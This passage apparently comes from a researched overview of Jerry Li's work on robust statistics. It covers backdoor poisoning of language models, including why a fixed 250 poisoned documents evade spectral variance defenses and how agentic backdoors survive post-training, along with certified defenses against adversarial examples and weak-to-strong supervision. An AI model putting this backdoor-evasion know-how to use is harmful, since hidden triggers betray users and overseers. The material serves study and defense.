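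The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the data. The same pattern appeared when the team fine-tuned existing models, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

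The next table shows the variance calculation for these cases. For the language models, the calculation uses the poisoned share of the text as the share of poisoned data points.

| Case | Poisoned share | Distance needed, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 250 CIFAR-10 images, within their class | 5% | 4.6 |
| The same images, within the whole training set | 0.5% | 14 |
| 250 documents, model with 600 million parameters | 0.0035% | 170 |
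| 250 documents, model with 13 billion parameters | 0.00016% | 790 |

A distance of 790 standard deviations from the mean is implausible for a poisoned point, because a typical clean point in 4,096 dimensions lies only about 64 away. Simply checking each point's distance from the mean would catch a point more than ten times as far out, without the spectral method. As the amount of clean data grows and the number of poisoned documents stays constant, the spectral signature fades, but the backdoor keeps working.

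This limits the kind of test that looks for unusual variance in the whole data set. If a defender could narrow the search to 5,000 documents that include all 250 poisoned ones, the poisoned share would again be 5%. In CIFAR-10 the class labels help narrow the search, as the first two rows show, but raw web text has no such labels.

Anthropic describes the 2025 study's result as holding for "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". In a smaller experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors survive post-training, the later stages that turn a raw language model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) have since tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, on models with up to 4 billion parameters. Backdoors from the first training stage survived clean post-training, and the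 attack succeeded more often in larger models. It sometimes succeeded even when only 0.0005% of the data was poisoned. At that share, the variance test would need a distance of about 450 standard deviations.

### Attacks that lower accuracy

Li uses the term "data poisoning" only for attacks meant to lower accuracy on ordinary test inputs. His 2019 notes describe neural networks as surprisingly hard to harm this way. The baseline attack randomly relabels a fraction ε of the training examples. For small ε, this lowers a network's test accuracy by about ε, and Li knew of no attack on ordinarily trained networks that lowered accuracy substantially more. But poisoning could often reduce the accuracy of undefended support vector machines or logistic regression much further, sometimes to zero.

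Linear regression shows why simple models are fragile. Suppose 1,000 clean points lie on a line through the origin with slope 1, and their squared x-values average 1. Now add ten copies of a point with x = 100 and y = 0. Least squares fits a single slope to all the data, and each planted point carries 10,000 times the weight of a typical clean one. The fitted slope falls from 1 to about 0.01, so 1% of corrupt data ruins the model. In Li's words, the attack manages to "entangle" the bad data with the good.

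A large network can avoid this compromise by memorising the planted examples while still fitting the rest, so the damage stays roughly proportional to their number. The same ability lets a network learn a backdoor without losing accuracy on clean data, but it also protects the network from cruder attacks. Li called designing an attack that overcomes this protection "a great open question".

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured how random corruption affects language models in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*. They trained pairs of models, one on clean data and one on poisoned data, and compared their perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, on clean text. The relative increase in perplexity roughly followed a power law, C·ε^a, where both C and the exponent a changed with model size and training time.

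The exponent was not a whole number, which is hard to explain. The loss is flat at the best parameters for clean data, so a shift of order ε in the parameters should raise it only by order ε². Halder and colleagues prove that this holds if the training objective is smooth enough, and show that heavy-tailed data, in which rare examples carry much of the information, can produce other exponents. In their regression model with a tail parameter of 3, the exponent is about 1.33 when data are plentiful relative to the number of parameters, and 0.6 when the amount of data and the number of parameters grow together. Halving the poisoned share would reduce the damage by about 60% in the first case and 34% in the second, compared with 75% for an exponent of 2. They only hypothesise that the same mechanism applies to language models. Their poisoning was random rather than optimised to do harm, so the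 experiments do not answer Li's question about stronger attacks.

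## Distribution shift, attacks at test time and AI safety

A model trained on clean data can still fail if there is distribution shift, meaning that the data it is used on differ from the training data. Li does not use the term in his opening lecture at the University of Washington in 2025 or in his 2019 notes on adversarial examples. Interpreting his results as being about distribution shift therefore goes beyond what he says there, and the mathematics supports only part of that interpretation.

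### Three kinds of shift

A corrupted training set is one kind of distribution shift. Suppose 95% of the training data come from the population the model will be used on, and 5% come from somewhere else. The training distribution then differs from the true one in at most 5% of its mass. Robust estimators can handle this difference, whether an attacker planted the 5% or someone included it by mistake. But the guarantee applies only to the population that supplied the other 95%. If a clinic trains a model mostly on adults and then uses it for children, filtering could even do harm by removing the few children in the data as outliers.

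Adversarial examples are a different problem because the attacker can slightly change every test input, leaving no untouched majority to rely on. In *Lecture 9* (2019), Li gives each input a set of allowed changes, which should not alter its meaning. The robust error is the share of inputs for which at least one allowed change leads to a wrong answer. The set usually contains all changes up to a given size. The ℓ2 norm measures size as ordinary distance, and the ℓ∞ norm measures it as the largest change to any single number in the input.

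Li finds such sets unsatisfactory because a slightly rotated picture of a dog still shows a dog, even though its pixel values may be far from the original ones. He mentions an attack that reduces accuracy on CIFAR-10 to below 3% with only one rotation and one translation. He suspects that defining the "correct" set of changes is "ill-posed and impossible", but he considers small changes worth studying because networks aren't robust even to those.

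Natural shift, such as a new hospital with different patients, can change every data point by a large amount. Suppose a model uses 100 independent, normally distributed measurements, and the average of each differs by half a standard deviation between two hospitals. The distributions of the two patient populations then share only about 1% of their probability mass. In robust statistics terms, about 99% of the data would be corrupt, and no estimator works with that much corruption. A guarantee against small changes to each input helps only if the new patients differ from the old ones by less than the guaranteed distance.

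### Four worlds

In *Lecture 11* (2019), Li asks why adversarial examples exist and describes four possible worlds. In the first, they are inevitable. In the other three, robust classifiers exist, but finding them takes more data, too much computation, or an algorithm that nobody has discovered yet. He illustrates the first three worlds with toy models, which he calls a huge oversimplification of natural images.

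The toy model for the inevitable case has two classes of Gaussian data in d dimensions. The noise has standard deviation 1 in every coordinate, and the class means are θ and −θ, where every coordinate of θ equals √(log d)/√d. At d = 10,000, each coordinate of θ is about 0.03, so a classifier that uses a single coordinate is right only about 51% of the time. A classifier that knows θ and uses all 10,000 coordinates errs on only about 0.1% of inputs. With on the order of d training examples, a classifier can learn θ well enough to have a very low error too.

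An adversary who can shift every coordinate by only 0.06 standard deviations can turn one class into a perfect copy of the other, because that is exactly the difference between the class means. No classifier can then do better than guessing. Half the shift is enough if the adversary moves both classes to the midpoint. Li also cites a more general theorem for data that a smooth function generates from Gaussian noise. It limits the robust accuracy of any classifier that gives no single answer more than half the time.

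Li's main objection is that people seem to be the robust classifiers we are looking for, "almost by definition". If so, robust classification of natural images is possible, and the toy model leaves out something important about those images. But people are bound to do well, because the allowed changes are those that people consider meaningless. Their success shows that a robust classifier exists for these changes, but not that a network can learn it from labelled photographs.

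The argument that robust classifiers need more data uses another Gaussian model, with a random class mean and much stronger noise. Without an adversary, one training example is enough for an error of 1%. If an adversary may change each of the d coordinates by up to r, a classifier needs at least on the order of r²·√d/log d examples to do noticeably better than guessing. For r = 1, and ignoring constants, that is 11 examples at d = 10,000 and 72 at d = 1,000,000. Li offers supporting evidence for this possibility and no specific objection. In experiments by Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues, robust classifiers on CIFAR-10 kept improving with more data after ordinary ones had levelled off. Additional unlabelled images also helped.

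To illustrate the computational explanation, Li constructs a problem in which the last coordinate of each input reveals the label, so an ordinary classifier can read it there. If an adversary sets that coordinate to zero, the classifier must use the remaining coordinates. These contain enough information to recover the label, but under a plausible assumption no efficient algorithm can do so. Li finds the computational explanation hard to rule out, since human brains compute differently and had much longer to become good at recognising images. But he worries that the examples are artificial, and he sees no way to test the hypothesis on real images.

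Li's entire section on the most optimistic world, where efficient robust classifiers exist, reads "To be determined...?"

### A guarantee from noisy votes

Whichever world is the real one, a defender can try to prove that a particular prediction will not change. A defence that comes with such a proof is a certified defence. Most early methods analysed the network layer by layer and became too slow or too imprecise for large networks. Randomised smoothing, which Li explains in *Lecture 14* (2019), treats the network as a black box and therefore works with any architecture:

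1. Make many copies of the input and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each.
2. Let the network classify every copy.
3. Report the class with the most votes.
4. Use the vote shares to compute a radius within which the winner cannot change.

If the winning class has probability p_a under the noise and the runner-up has p_b, the certified radius in the ℓ2 norm is

(σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_a) − Φ⁻¹(p_b)),

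where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. With σ = 0.5, p_a = 0.9 and p_b = 0.1, the two values are 1.28 and −1.28, so the radius is 0.64. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. An attacker who spreads a change of size 0.64 evenly over all of them can alter each by about 0.012, or 3 of the 255 brightness steps.

The guarantee holds because a small change to the input moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly. The shifted cloud mostly overlaps the original, so the vote shares cannot change much. The winner's share falls most when the network's decision boundary is flat and perpendicular to the attacker's change. In the example, a change of size 0.3 could then reduce that share from 90% to 75%, and a change of 0.64 would reduce it to 50%.

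Nobody can compute the exact probabilities for a deep network, so the method estimates them from the votes, which makes the certificate probabilistic. Li suggests using 10,000 noisy copies. Even if all of them agree, they only show with 99.9% confidence that p_a is at least 0.9993, which limits the radius to 3.2σ. Larger radii require many more copies, and using 100,000 raises the limit only to 3.8σ. Increasing σ also gives a larger radius for the same votes, but the added noise makes the images harder to recognise.

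### The results of 2019 and 2020

An ordinary network classifies noisy images badly, so it has to be trained to handle noise. The best earlier method added random noise to the training images. Salman, Yang, Li and colleagues (2019) added adversarial changes as well, in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*. For each training image, they searched for a small change that would most reduce the smoothed classifier's probability for the correct label, then trained the network on noisy copies of the changed image. Attacking the network itself instead of the smoothed classifier, as ordinary adversarial training does, gave noticeably worse certificates. The guarantee comes from the noisy vote after training, since the training itself is a heuristic.

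The next table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, meaning the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the one stated. The last column gives results for classifiers that also use pre-training on other images and unlabelled data.

| ℓ2 radius | Earlier smoothing | Salman and colleagues | With additional data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 61% | 73% | 81% |
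| 0.5 | 43% | 58% | 63% |
| 1.0 | 22% | 38% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 7% | 18% | 18% |

On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose from 49% to 56%. These were the best results of their time, but 44% of the ImageNet test images had no correct, certified answer even at this small radius. The additional data helped most at small radii and made almost no difference at large ones.

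*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020), which Li also co-authored, compared how well different types of noise work against different kinds of change to the input. It improved the results for the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all changes to the input. At an ℓ1 radius of 2 on ImageNet, replacing the usual noise with uniform noise raised certified accuracy from 26% to 42%.

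They also proved that if a method uses only the probabilities of the labels under noise, the largest ℓ∞ change it can usefully certify is on the order of 1/√d, whatever the noise and even if the noise varies from input to input. Ignoring constants, this is between 4 and 5 brightness steps for a CIFAR-10 image. Doubling an image's height and width multiplies d by four and so halves the limit, although the picture looks the same to a person. A method that uses more information about the network than these probabilities might do better.

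### Certified robustness in 2025 and 2026

*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) calls smoothing the state of the art in robustness certification because it scales to large networks. But certifying one input typically takes tens or hundreds of thousands of noisy samples. The method was also built for classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels. A system that writes free text has no such list, so there is no obvious way to count votes.

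*RRISE* (2026) reduces the computation by training a second model to predict the results of the vote. One run of this model replaces thousands of runs of the original network, with nearly the same certified accuracy. The method is worthwhile when a user has to certify many inputs for the same network and noise level. It sets its safety margin by conformal calibration, which uses held-out examples to estimate how wrong the predictions can be. This normally assumes that new inputs resemble the held-out ones, so natural shift could weaken the certificate.

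Another approach is to build a Lipschitz network, whose output can change only at a limited rate as the input changes. Li told his students in 2019 that attempts to do this directly typically did not work very well. *LipNeXt* (2026) has since scaled the approach to billion-parameter models. Its certificates are deterministic, whereas a certificate from smoothing usually has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, which the paper describes as too high for security-critical uses.

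All these certificates cover changes of a limited size in a chosen norm. In *Lecture 15*, Li points out how little was known in 2019 about other changes. He knew of no certified defence that could handle an attacker altering many more than five or six pixels by any amount. He called finding a meaningful certified defence against changes that move brightness from one part of an image to another an excellent open question. Physical attacks, such as stickers on a road sign, took hours or days to compute, so training against them was impractical. Li later worked on this problem with Nabeel Hingun, Chawin Sitawarin and David Wagner, and in 2023 they published REAP, a benchmark of realistic adversarial patches.

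### Why Li cares about robustness

Li gives two reasons for studying adversarial examples in *Lecture 9*. The first, a practical one, is that people increasingly use image recognition for security-sensitive purposes, and a self-driving car that fails to detect the car in front of it is dangerous. He mentions researchers at Tencent who made Tesla's Autopilot turn on the windscreen wipers or change lanes, and another team whose patches made a network mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign.

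His second reason is that adversarial examples expose gaps in our understanding of neural networks. This reason would hold even if nobody ever attacked a deployed system. An adversarial change to a picture of a cat can fool a network even though any human viewer would still see a cat. The network must therefore be relying on something other than the features that make the animal a cat, contrary to a common view.

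Both reasons concern the reliability of machine learning systems that people already use. Neither these notes nor Li's home page mentions risks from advanced AI, such as losing control of a system more capable than its supervisors, but two of his joint papers come closer to that subject.

### Moral judgements and weak supervisors

The earlier paper is *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2021), which Li wrote with Dan Hendrycks, Collin Burns, Steven Basart, Andrew Critch, Dawn Song and Jacob Steinhardt. It introduced ETHICS, a dataset that tests whether language models can predict common moral judgements about short descriptions of situations. Parts of it have since become too easy. EleutherAI's *weak to strong*, a study of learning from weaker models, excluded three of the ETHICS datasets because all three models it tested scored above 0.999 out of 1. A model with such a score can tell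 which answer people would give, but it might not act accordingly.

The other paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), concerns supervision. If AI systems become more capable than people, people will have to train them with feedback that is sometimes wrong. Burns and colleagues studied a version of this problem by training a strong language model on the answers of a weaker one. The strong model consistently outperformed its supervisor, an effect known as weak-to-strong generalisation. Results were good on standard language tasks, but the strong model usually recovered only about 10% of the gap between its supervisor's performance and its own potential when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. This was the task closest to how companies train assistants.

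Scott Geng, Dutch Hansen and Li analyzed the effect mathematically in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization is Nearly Inevitable (in Linear Models)* (2026). Their teacher and student are both logistic regression models, which multiply each input feature by a weight and turn the sum into a probability. The student learns only from the teacher's feedback. According to PulseAugur's *Linear models exhibit weak-to-strong generalization, challenging prior theory*, they show that under certain data distributions the student almost inevitably benefits, even if it has no more capacity than the teacher. It can surpass both the teacher and its own earlier performance.

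Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) point out in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that the result depends on stopping training in time. A simplified picture, not the paper's proof, shows why. Each model is a point, and its error is its distance from the correct weights. The student starts 3 units away, and the teacher is 4 units away in a perpendicular direction. Training moves the student in a straight line towards the teacher. After 36% of the way, the student is only 2.4 units from the correct weights, closer than either model was at the start. If training continues to the end, the student becomes a copy of the teacher, with an error of 4.

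In high dimensions, two unrelated errors are almost always close to perpendicular, so such an improvement is easy to get. But if the teacher and student err in the same direction, the student would move from 3 units to 4 without ever improving. AI supervision therefore depends heavily on whether the mistakes in human feedback are unrelated to the model's own. A model that learned from human writing may share many human misconceptions, and the linear picture gives no reason to expect weak feedback to correct them.

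Robust statistics does not solve this problem either. Its guarantees assume that most of the data are clean, but a weak teacher may be slightly wrong about every example.

A student can also beat its teacher without early stopping. Zeinalpour and Najafi study linear regression in which the student trains until it fits the teacher's labels exactly, and it can still do better than the teacher if the number of labelled examples is in an intermediate range. With too few examples the student learns too little, and with too many it also picks up the teacher's errors. They cite experiments on language models in which adding more teacher-labelled examples eventually eliminated the benefit. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* shows that a larger student can gain from its size alone, but proves limits on how much it can gain.

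A related experiment suggests that weak data can help train real assistants. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) tested preference tuning, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The team tuned Tülu 3, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, on pairs of answers written by weak models. It scored 0.4 points higher on average than with the original recipe, which used a strong model to produce better answers. Although both answers in each pair were weak, the model could apparently learn from the difference in quality between them. The index ML Anthology lists Geng and a Jerry Li as authors. This is probably the same Li, but the index mixes up several researchers of that name.
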